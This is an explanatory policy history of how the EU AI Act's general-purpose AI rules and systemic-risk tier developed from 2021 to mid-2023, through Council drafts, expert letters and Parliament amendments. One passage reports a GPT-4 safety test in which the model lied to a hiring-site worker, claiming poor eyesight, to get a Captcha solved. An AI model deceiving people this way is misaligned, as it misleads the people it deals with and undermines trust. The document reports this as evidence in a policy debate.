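# The European Parliament's 2023 rules for foundation models and the origin of the AI Act's systemic-risk tier

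## The draft AI Act before ChatGPT, 2021 to 2022

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024. Part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market has some duties, and companies with the most capable models have heavier ones because the Act treats these models as carrying "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations.

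The Commission's proposal contained none of this. The European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" to its version in June 2023, and negotiators settled on the two tiers that December. In the same years, researchers and campaigners published papers and open letters about the dangers of such models. Many of the successive drafts are now public, so readers can check their dates and wording to see which of those arguments reached the law. They have to start with the drafts written before ChatGPT, because the alarm that followed its release could not have influenced them.

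### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the national governments sit, have equal powers over the proposal. Each first settles its own amended version, called a negotiating position in the Parliament and a "general approach" in the Council. Neither version is law. Negotiators for the two bodies then meet the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, until they have a single text that both bodies can approve.

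In the Council, civil servants do most of the drafting. A working party on telecommunications went through the AI Act article by article, and the member states' ambassadors then cleared the result for the ministers. The government holding the Council's rotating six-month presidency writes the compromise texts. Slovenia held the presidency in the second half of 2021, France in the first half of 2022 and the Czech Republic in the second.

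In the Parliament, a member called the rapporteur leads each file, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow it. The AI Act had two rapporteurs because two committees shared it. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, led for the committee on the internal market and consumer protection, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led for the committee on civil liberties. Three more committees had a say in parts of the text. The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) records that the rapporteurs presented a draft report in April 2022 and that the two lead committees planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023. The Parliament was therefore some months behind the Council.

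### A law about uses

The Commission built its proposal on EU product-safety law, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices. A manufacturer checks its product against the legal requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the product and may then sell it anywhere in the EU. The draft applied this procedure to software rather literally. In the articles reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), a high-risk AI system had to carry a visible, legible and indelible CE marking or, failing that, have one on its packaging or accompanying documents. The declaration had to stay on file for ten years. Companies could check most high-risk systems themselves if the systems were not part of an already regulated product. The exception was software that uses bodily features to identify people at a distance, where an outside body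 had to take part in the check.

These duties apply to the **provider**, the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) based a provider's obligations on what its system was for, sorting uses of AI into four levels of risk. The law would ban uses that posed an unacceptable risk, including some kinds of social scoring, and allow high-risk uses under strict conditions. Limited-risk uses would mostly require telling people that they were dealing with a machine, and minimal-risk uses would remain unrestricted. The Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the later deal on these models.

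Sorting systems this way requires knowing each one's "intended purpose". The drafts define that as the use the provider has in mind, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a firm markets a program for ranking job applicants by their CVs, that is the program's intended purpose. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so before selling the program the firm has to manage the risks, check the training data, write the documentation and make human oversight possible. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) draws the comparison with a spam filter, which would face no such obligations.

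A general text model can draft a wedding speech, summarise a contract or rank CVs that a user pastes in. Its developer has named no particular purpose, so there is nothing to compare with the draft Act's list of high-risk uses. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the same difficulty, that a risk class attaches to a purpose and general-purpose AI by definition has no specific one.

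In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, the Commission urged suppliers of software tools and "pre-trained models" to cooperate with providers "as appropriate", but expected nothing more of them. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, officials were thinking of narrow models that do one job, such as classifying images, and assumed that a firm building a high-risk product would get the information it needed from its suppliers.

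### Foundation models and the firms that build on them

That assumption was already becoming outdated in 2021. Gstrein and colleagues divide recent AI into three generations. In the first, developers trained a separate model for each task, and these models generalised poorly. One that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did markedly worse on similar scans from another. In the second, which began in the 2010s, developers trained a larger model on one task and then adjusted it for others. The third consists of **foundation models**, which developers train on very broad data at very large scale so that one model can serve many tasks. Much of what these models can do emerges from the data and was not deliberately designed.

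A company that builds its own product on someone else's model is a **downstream provider**. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a software firm that builds a foundation model into a system for screening job applicants. Under the 2021 proposal, this firm was the provider of a high-risk system and was responsible for all of it, including training data it had not chosen and might never see. The model's developer had chosen that data but was subject only to the recital's request to cooperate. Teichmann argues that duties should fall on whoever has control, and by that standard the proposal put a large share of them on the wrong company.

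The Council's rules for general-purpose AI set no threshold for training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into training a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or **FLOP**, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A rough estimate is the number of operations the computers perform each second multiplied by the number of seconds they spend on training. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^14 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days, slightly below the threshold in the final Act. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that the idea of using training compute to identify risky models came up late in the negotiations.

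### Slovenia leaves general-purpose AI out

The first Council of the EU draft to address general-purpose AI, dated 29 November 2021, exempted it. The Slovenian presidency added an Article 52a and a matching recital on "general purpose AI systems", meaning systems for widely applicable functions such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions. Under the recital, these systems had no intended purpose in the sense of the law, so selling or using one would not in itself trigger any of the law's requirements. Anyone who then put the system to a regulated use, or built it into a regulated product, would become the provider and take on all the duties.

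The Slovenian text gave general-purpose AI its own article, but that article explicitly excluded general-purpose AI, which the Commission's proposal had not mentioned. Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, which helped to shape the later rules, generously describes this draft as "the earliest hint that the use-case structure had a gap".

### France reverses the exclusion

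Six months later, the French presidency replaced Article 52a with a new title of three articles, 4a to 4c, in the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) of 13 May. Under this text, the lack of an intended purpose no longer exempted providers from the law. If a general-purpose system *might* serve as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, its provider had to meet selected high-risk requirements. Where those requirements mentioned the intended purpose, providers of general-purpose systems were to read "possible use".

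The selection covered risk management, data quality, technical documentation, instructions for use, and accuracy and security. It left out automatic logging and human oversight, which depend more on how a finished product runs. Providers could check their own compliance. They had to give downstream providers the information they needed for their own high-risk products, subject to protection for trade secrets. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt from all these requirements.

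The French text regulated *systems*, while the final Act regulates *models*. Later accounts often draw this contrast, but it is less sharp than it sounds, because Article 4a applied the duties even where a company supplied its system "as a pre-trained model" and left further training to the customer. A developer that sold only a bare model could therefore already fall under the draft in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT.

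### The Czech presidency postpones the details

The Czech presidency kept the French structure, but the requirements would no longer apply directly. Under the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), dated 23 September, the Commission would first have to carry out a detailed impact assessment and then adopt an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation that sets out how to apply a law. The same draft stopped large companies from using small partner firms to claim the small-business exemption. A month later, the Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022) added fines for providers of general-purpose systems who broke the rules.

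In the final version, the Council of the EU gave the Commission 18 months from the law's entry into force to adopt the implementing act. The French selection had grown into the complete chapter of high-risk requirements, which the Commission was to adapt to general-purpose systems based on technical feasibility and market developments. This duty was broader than the French one on paper, but nobody could say what it would contain in practice. In its cover note, the Council explained that it chose an implementing act because this would let the member states "keep the final say". *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* adds that the choice spared governments a clash at a time when their views were diverging.

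Industry disliked even the postponed version. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, objected that broad rules for general-purpose AI conflicted with the law's risk-based approach, and pointed out that the Commission had not included them. It warned that Europe would lose access to such systems in high-risk fields, and it wanted an impact assessment in consultation with all stakeholders. The Council's final text does provide for a consultation and an impact assessment, but this is weak evidence that BusinessEurope influenced it, since impact assessments are a standard request in Brussels and a standard way to delay legislation.

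### The way out

A provider could avoid the implementing act's requirements, whatever they turned out to be. Article 4c exempted a company from all of Article 4b, including the duty to inform downstream providers, if it had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or other information that came with its system. The developer of a general text model could state in its terms that customers must not use the model for recruitment, credit scoring or anything else on the high-risk list. If a downstream firm ignored the terms and built a CV-screening tool, that firm would be the tool's provider and would be solely responsible for it.

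The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps against it. Read strictly, the misuse condition might have denied the exemption to any popular model, because a company with millions of customers can hardly believe that all of them obey the terms of use. A loose reading would have made the whole title optional. The text gave no test for choosing between the two readings. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* takes the loose one and says that model providers could have avoided regulation through their use policies.

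The Council's rules also did not distinguish between systems by capability. A modest translation program and the largest language model in the world fell into the same category and carried the same duties, which concerned only the uses on the high-risk list. The rules did not address dangers that came from the model itself, whatever product it was used in. The word "systemic" appears once in the summary of changes to the October draft, in a line about the new European AI Board, which was to help national authorities investigate "risks of systemic nature that may stem from AI systems". That line was unrelated to general-purpose AI and imposed no duties on providers.

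### ChatGPT arrives

The ambassadors unanimously approved the Council's text on 18 November 2022 and sent it to the ministers without changes. On 30 November the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that ran on a large language model, to the public. The ministers adopted the November text as the Council's general approach on 6 December.

Gstrein and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. No consumer software had grown so fast before. ChatGPT was a general text model with no intended purpose, and the public used it directly, so there was no downstream provider to carry the duties. People who had warned about this gap since 2021 now had an example that politicians knew, and Uuk writes that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore".

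The Council could no longer act on it before the trilogue without reopening a position that all its members had just accepted. In the Parliament, Benifei and Tudorache's draft report was eight months old and had not yet gone to a committee vote.

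## What experts argued about general-purpose AI, 2021 to mid-2023

Researchers and campaigners began writing to politicians about general-purpose AI in August 2021, before ChatGPT drew politicians' attention to it. They gave different reasons for extending the law to it. Some feared **catastrophic risk**, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Others objected to harm that companies were already causing with these models, such as discrimination and leaks of personal data. A third argument was that fairness between companies required a large model's maker to carry its share of the legal duties, because a small firm that builds on the model cannot inspect or repair it.

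The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which later called for a pause in AI development, used all of these arguments at one time or another, so they did not belong to separate camps. This makes it harder to tell which argument led to a given line of the law.

### Early warnings

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. In August 2021 it answered the Commission's public consultation with its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). The paper addressed much more immediate problems than the $25 million grant programme FLI was preparing at the time, which targeted events that could cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation.

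The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021) summarised the main request on general-purpose AI as a complete risk assessment of each system instead of a classification by a single use. FLI gave the example of a program for schools that would face rules when it assessed students' performance but not when it made biased recommendations in teaching material.

FLI applied the same reasoning to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT. In the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, it argued that future systems would be even more general, so providers should assess every intended use and every foreseeable misuse. Its evidence was modest and easy to check. *Literature note on Future of Life*, a student's summary of the paper, mentions GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims to shootings, bombs and murder, as well as targeted election advertising, which may barely affect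 any one voter but still matter to a whole country.

A Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival also responded that month, welcoming the Commission's draft in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties was more worried. In *A serious loophole in Europe’s draft AI Regulation?*, Ryan and Shrishak warned on its behalf that the law would not apply to many AI systems, and used GPT-3 as an example of general-purpose AI.

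Slovenian officials drafted the Council's first text on general-purpose AI, which came almost four months after FLI's paper. They may have read these warnings, but their text exempted general-purpose AI.

### The small firm and the model's maker

In spring 2022 the debate shifted from what the draft overlooked to who would bear the consequences. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) took up a problem that ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, had set out in a policy paper. A start-up left with all the duties for a high-risk product might find them too expensive to meet, or even impossible, because some of the faults would lie inside a model that it could not examine. European firms might then avoid the best models or depend entirely on their suppliers' goodwill.

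This argument is about costs and competition and does not require any view about how dangerous AI will become. FLI presented it in economic terms, describing the model makers as almost exclusively large American or Chinese multinationals. Assessing the model once would also save work for the hundreds of companies that might build on it.

FLI proposed wording for articles that would have required providers of general-purpose systems to meet the draft Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible. Providers would also have had to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems in an EU database and have an outside body check compliance before a system went on sale. The French presidency's text of 13 May 2022 put several of these duties on developers but let them check their own compliance. Both sets of articles were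 numbered 4a to 4c, but this is poor evidence of copying. FLI described the French as already considering a move to Article 4a, so both sides were following the same discussion, and FLI's paper can have preceded the French text by two weeks at most.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended that the AI Act cover general-purpose systems by default and that their creators share responsibility for their safety. According to FLI, Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the Parliament, included a version of this recommendation in his first draft opinion for the legal affairs committee. This is FLI's own account of its influence, but it names a person and a document, and it dates from half a year before ChatGPT's release.

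In October 2022 FLI published an open letter from ten civil society organisations, including the digital-rights groups European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reports that the signatories wanted developers and users to share the duties according to each one's control, resources and capabilities.

The most detailed version came from ALLAI's president, Catelijne Muller. In *General Purpose AI* (2023), she went through the draft's high-risk requirements one by one and considered which of them a model's maker could meet without knowing the final product. She found only a few that the maker could not, including a rule that two people must confirm certain identifications.

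Other requirements depended on the model's maker. A downstream firm cannot keep proper logs if the underlying system cannot record what it does. Technical controls that let a person oversee the system most likely have to be built into its core. The French text had left out both logging and human oversight. Muller accepted that the people using the product do the overseeing, but pointed out that the draft required the system to be designed to make oversight possible.

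Muller drew on product-safety law to answer the objection that model makers could not foresee what customers would do. That law requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable use", so she argued that a maker that can foresee its model being used in recruitment should meet the high-risk requirements. Some customers might retrain a model, for example to detect tumours. For those cases, the draft Act already provided for identifying gaps in the training data, and the maker could tell customers about them.

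Muller accepted that a general model might always have to meet high-risk standards, even when people used it to write wedding speeches. She thought this would raise quality overall. BusinessEurope complained that broad rules undermined the risk-based approach. That complaint has some merit, since a law that treats nearly every general model as high-risk no longer sorts them by use.

The fairness argument also depends on the model's maker being the larger company. That was usually true in 2022 and 2023, but the same reasoning would give a small European firm training its own model duties it might struggle to afford.

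### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's best-known intervention was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It was not written for the AI Act and did not mention it.

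During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. FLI also wanted longer-term measures, including new regulators, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and a system for auditing and certification. It did not ask anyone to withdraw existing products or stop AI research in general.

The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures. Some of the early ones were fake. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) blamed malicious additions and said it had tightened its checks. FLI staff drafted the letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused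 groups. The other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign.

Advocates of a pause pointed out that leading laboratories said they were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. They argued that the laboratories' models were improving quickly, that nobody could reliably predict or control them, and that competition discouraged any one company from slowing down. In their view, a law that regulated only how AI was used would come too late if the danger arose during training.

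Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups and a small shareholder in the AI company Anthropic, brought this argument to its widest audience in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth (2023) wrote that the compute used to train AI models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, and that research on keeping such systems working toward human goals, known as alignment, had not kept up. In 2021, fewer than 100 people worked on alignment at the main laboratories, including about 2% of the staff at DeepMind and 7% at OpenAI.

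He also described a safety test in which researchers had GPT-4 ask a worker on a hiring website to solve a Captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. The test is good evidence that a model could deceive a person while carrying out a task, but much weaker evidence of danger to humanity, since the researchers had set the task. Muller notes that OpenAI's preliminary tests had found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself autonomously.

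Hogarth's proposals went further than the letter. He imagined an "Island", a sealed, highly secure facility that would be the only legal place to build "God-like" AI. An intergovernmental body like the physics laboratory CERN might run it. Governments could regulate narrower systems much as they regulate new medicines. In the meantime, he wanted governments to control access to the most advanced chips and question company leaders under oath.

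### From "more powerful than GPT-4" to a compute threshold

The letter mentioned compute twice but gave no number. It quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced projects might agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and it called for governments to track "large pools of computational capability".

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute addressed this in its answers to common questions, first published the same day, 31 March. It claimed most researchers agreed that the total compute used to train a system was "a good proxy for how powerful it is". A pause could therefore apply to training runs above some compute threshold.

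Two weeks later, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), turned this into a policy. FLI argued that compute largely tracks both a general-purpose system's capabilities and the size of its risks. It also argued that governments can monitor compute more easily than talent, data or algorithms, because compute is fairly easy to measure and few companies supply the necessary chips. It therefore recommended that governments make access to large amounts of compute conditional on a full risk assessment. OpenAI had not released a compute figure for GPT-4, the letter's reference point, but an outside estimate that FLI cited put it at about eight times that of the next closest model and about 71 times that of GPT-3.

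In its paper, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) praised the conformity assessments in the EU's draft AI Act and called for compulsory outside audits of models that were general-purpose, trained on large amounts of compute, or likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. It also wanted developers of general-purpose AI to be strictly liable for harm, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. FLI had published the reasoning behind a compute threshold by mid-April 2023, and concrete proposals to put one into the AI Act followed later that year.

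### The researchers whose work the letter cited

According to the letter's opening sentence, AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The first source in the footnote was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Mitchell and a co-author. The paper warned, among other things, that fluent machine-generated text misleads people into thinking a mind produced it.

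Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected to how the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had cited their work in its open letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they accused FLI of the exaggeration they had warned about. They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and argued that such language shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They also said the letter addressed none of the harms already happening: the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

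Gebru and her co-authors asked lawmakers for transparency above all. They argued that companies should have to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also wanted people already affected by AI, such as migrants at automated borders or artists whose work companies had taken, to have a say in the rules. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks.

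Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, objected for a different reason. She had argued that present-day AI could already worsen existential threats such as climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Her view is hard to place in a debate between present harm and future catastrophe, because she saw a catastrophic risk in ordinary systems.

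FLI's president, Max Tegmark, replied that citing a researcher in the letter implied only that they endorsed the specific sentence, not the whole letter. This defence fails for the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, because the sentence asserted human-competitive intelligence, which its authors rejected. Tegmark's other answer, that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, was stronger. FLI's record supported him, as it had been writing to the EU about biased language models since 2021. Dan Hendrycks, another researcher the letter cited, stood by it.

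Urs Gasser, a professor of technology governance in Munich, argued in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023) that a pause in AI training would not work because nobody could enforce it worldwide or put the requested rules in place within six months. He preferred managing risk from development through use, with stricter requirements where the possible harm is greater, and thought the EU was right to take this approach.

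### The AI Now brief

Gebru next addressed the AI Act directly. She helped to lead a policy brief published in April 2023 by the AI Now Institute, a research group studying the power of the technology industry. In the brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, Kak, Myers West and colleagues (2023) asked the EU to regulate general-purpose AI throughout its life, starting with the choice of training data. More than 50 people and organisations signed it.

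These experts based their case on faults that pass from a model into the products built on it. General-purpose models had produced hate speech against minorities and had repeated phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data. The experts argued that such harm would occur whatever a customer did with the model, and that only a change to the model itself could prevent it. That claim is too strong, because a customer can filter some of a model's output. But a filter does not remove a medical record from the model, and customers rarely know what the model contains that they would need to filter.

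The brief also made the fairness argument. It said that companies downstream usually could not "access and interpret core components" of a model, while its developer could. It argued that a law that did not cover development would let large companies profit from products built far downstream and escape responsibility for them.

Kak and colleagues were especially critical of the Council's exemption for developers who ruled out high-risk uses. They compared such a disclaimer to online privacy notices, which people seldom read and which rarely tell them what happens to their data. They argued that the exemption would give developers less reason to examine their models and leave companies with fewer resources liable.

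They also warned against designing the law around ChatGPT. They wanted the Act to also cover statistical models that cloud companies sell for many purposes, which may end up predicting patients' health risks or allocating welfare benefits, so they liked the Council's broad definition of general-purpose AI. Muller disliked that definition because it included "pattern detection", which nearly all AI systems do, and she expected the vagueness to create loopholes.

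Kak and colleagues urged caution about testing because researchers had no settled way of measuring the harm a general model might do, and a model with a high average score could still perform much worse for racial minorities. They warned that if the law endorsed narrow tests, companies would treat them as boxes to tick.

The brief reached politicians while the Parliament was still settling its position. Days later, on 17 April, twelve MEPs published an open letter calling for rules on powerful general-purpose AI, as SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported.

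### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit that Hendrycks directs, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said they wanted to open up discussion because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

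Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leaders from Meta had signed. In the same release, Hendrycks also called for action on immediate problems such as misinformation.

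The pause letter had called for these companies to stop training their next models. The new statement contained no specific request, which probably helps explain why their chief executives could sign it. Its influence on legislation is also hard to trace, because it proposed no duty, definition or threshold that a drafter could copy. It appeared only two weeks before the Parliament adopted its text, and any influence on that text would have had to come through the general mood.

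### Agreement on the model, disagreement on its risks

By June 2023 nearly everyone in this debate wanted the law to apply to companies that develop models, regardless of how customers use them. They disagreed with those who wanted the Act to regulate only uses, a position several governments defended that November. FLI and its critics shared some practical demands, such as independent scrutiny and more responsibility for developers.

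Experts disagreed about which models the law should cover. The pause FLI proposed concerned "a very small pool of actors", and Hogarth wanted the strictest regime for systems that did not yet exist. Kak and colleagues wanted a category wide enough to include mundane models that help decide who gets welfare payments. Muller wanted coverage to depend on whether someone might foreseeably use a model in a high-risk field, regardless of the model's size. A compute threshold suits FLI's concern but does little to protect welfare claimants, because small models can also treat them unfairly.

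Both sides also used the word "systemic", which later appeared in the name of the Act's upper tier. Kak and colleagues called the risks of general-purpose models "inherently systemic" because they affect whole populations as well as individuals. In the same month, Hogarth wrote that governments regulate biological research differently "depending on the level of systemic risk", by which he meant the danger of a disaster. The Act's drafters could have taken the word from either of them, or from the EU's existing rules for banks and online platforms, so its use in the Act is weak evidence of whose argument prevailed.

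Longer shared phrases are better evidence of influence. Kai Zenner, who ran Voss's office and worked on the Act, defended the Parliament's approach in a mid-2023 essay, *A law for foundation models*. He wrote that a downstream firm lacks the capacity to "access and interpret core components" of the model, such as its training data and "evaluation gaps" (Zenner, 2023). The AI Now brief had made the same point in the same words. Zenner also repeated Hogarth's advice to tackle existing harm and future threats at the same time, and Hogarth's comparison with virus research that moratoria had sometimes halted.

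In his essay, Zenner, who was close to the drafting, used the AI Now reasoning to explain why the AI Act should put duties on model developers. He discussed the danger of an AGI that escapes human control separately, writing that AGI and the AI Act were "not really a good fit" and that governments should deal with it through international cooperation. The essay shows that he knew both sets of arguments well, but it came after the Parliament's vote, so it cannot show which arguments shaped the text.

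## How MEPs rewrote their draft, February to June 2023

Drafts and news reports from before the vote are better evidence than Zenner's essay, because their dates show what MEPs had already written when each expert letter appeared. The two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, first tried to regulate ChatGPT through the list of high-risk uses. In mid-March 2023 they proposed duties for developers of general-purpose AI, and six weeks later the political groups agreed on a version of them.

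### Text generators on the high-risk list

The rapporteurs had wanted to treat text generators as high-risk since before ChatGPT existed. Their April 2022 draft report to the European Parliament added two kinds of system to the high-risk list because of "their potential for deception": those that make deepfakes of real people, and those that write complex text, such as news articles, novels or scientific papers, which a reader would wrongly take for human work.

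Benifei and Tudorache also wrote that the law should not exclude any type of AI in advance, "including general purpose AI". This ruled out an exemption like Slovenia's, but it gave developers no duties simply for making a model. Obligations still depended on how the AI was used, and a provider that could not meet them for objective reasons could agree with its users to share them.

MEPs then tabled more than 3,000 amendments, according to Euronews (2023). One of Tudorache's, dated 13 June 2022, softened the rule on text generators by exempting systems used only for content that a human reviews and for which someone in the EU is legally liable (Parltrack, *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*). Parliament heavily debated general-purpose AI from that summer, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying.

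On 6 February 2023 the rapporteurs circulated a compromise version of the high-risk list that still included text generators, as PYMNTS (2023) reported. By then commentators were reading the entry as a rule about ChatGPT. Scholars at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, said it was reportedly a "last-minute addition". In *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage* (2023), the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, accused the EU of "hitting the panic button".

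The think tank was wrong about the timing. A reply published the same month, *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, traced the wording to the amendments of June 2022, and most of it was already in the rapporteurs' draft of April 2022. The reply also overstated its case by arguing that ChatGPT was obviously outside the rule because its users know they are dealing with a machine and see the text before anyone publishes it. Tudorache's exemption covered only systems used "exclusively" for reviewed content, and OpenAI could not promise that millions of users would always review the text.

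The same reply made the better criticism that the amendment put text generators under a new heading, "Other applications", that was too vague. The other headings in the list named specific fields, such as law enforcement. Because the Commission could add new uses under existing headings, this one would have let it extend the law to almost anything without going back to the Parliament and the Council.

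MEPs and campaigners disliked the listing for opposite reasons. Axel Voss, who followed the file for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), said it "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), thought it was too narrow. He told The European Conservative that other general-purpose systems also posed risks and needed rules.

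Tudorache did not yet plan to write such rules. In February he told Reuters that generative AI (systems that produce text or images) was "not going to be covered" in any depth. Reuters journalists Coulter and Mukherjee later quoted him in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* as saying, "I am more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator."

### The first duties for developers, 14 March

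Within a month he had changed course. On 7 March, *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Volpicelli, 2023) reported that the chatbot was sending European rulemakers "back to the drawing board". On 14 March, the rapporteurs presented other MEPs with a set of obligations for general-purpose AI. The news site Euractiv obtained the proposals, and *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) summarised Euractiv's report the next day.

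The rapporteurs defined general-purpose AI as a system "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Providers would have to

- submit to external audits of the system's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how far people can understand why it produces a given output);
- document the risks that they could not reduce;
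- look for biases in their training data and correct them.

A company that substantially modified someone else's system would take on the duties of a high-risk provider.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day, so the rapporteurs had almost certainly finished their text before they could see what the new model did. They had also finished it before the pause letter, dated 22 March. That day, AFP's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023) quoted Tudorache promising rules "to govern general-purpose AI, and foundational models in particular".

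Much of the March wording survived in the Parliament's June text. The definition changed only slightly, although the term it defined was now "foundation model" instead of general-purpose AI. Zenner, who worked for Voss, wrote in *A law for foundation models* that the definition stayed close to one from Stanford University. He also quoted the qualities that the June text required of a foundation model, which include all four that Meyer had listed for the audits in March. Stanford's definition is therefore the clearest sign of expert influence on this part of the text, and the rapporteurs were using it before any of the open letters of 2023.

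### The letter of 17 April

The rapporteurs' proposals came late for the Parliament's timetable. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, the two lead committees were to vote by the end of March and the full Parliament in mid-April. The committees missed the March deadline and set a new date of 26 April.

MEPs faced outside pressure in the meantime. TNW reported that Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT over data privacy and that France and Spain had opened investigations. In its 13 April brief, the AI Now Institute called for rules covering the development of general-purpose AI. The same day, Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported that the Parliament's negotiators rejected a moratorium but would bring general-purpose AI into the law.

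Four days later, twelve MEPs explained their position in an open letter, "A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament". They were the text's negotiators: the two rapporteurs, eight shadow rapporteurs, and two members who led other committees' opinions on the file. Three belonged to the EPP, three to the Greens, and two each to the Social Democrats, the liberal Renew group and the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists. No one from the Left group or the far-right Identity and Democracy group signed. Voss signed, although he had opposed putting ChatGPT on the high-risk list.

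The MEPs began by describing the AI Act as a tool "meant to cover specific high-risk use-cases" and said that it also needed preliminary rules for "the development and deployment" of powerful general-purpose systems. They promised to include in the Act "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models". Covering development departed from the Commission's proposal, but the rapporteurs had already made that change in March, and Tudorache had announced it to the press. The April statement added a public commitment from negotiators in five political groups.

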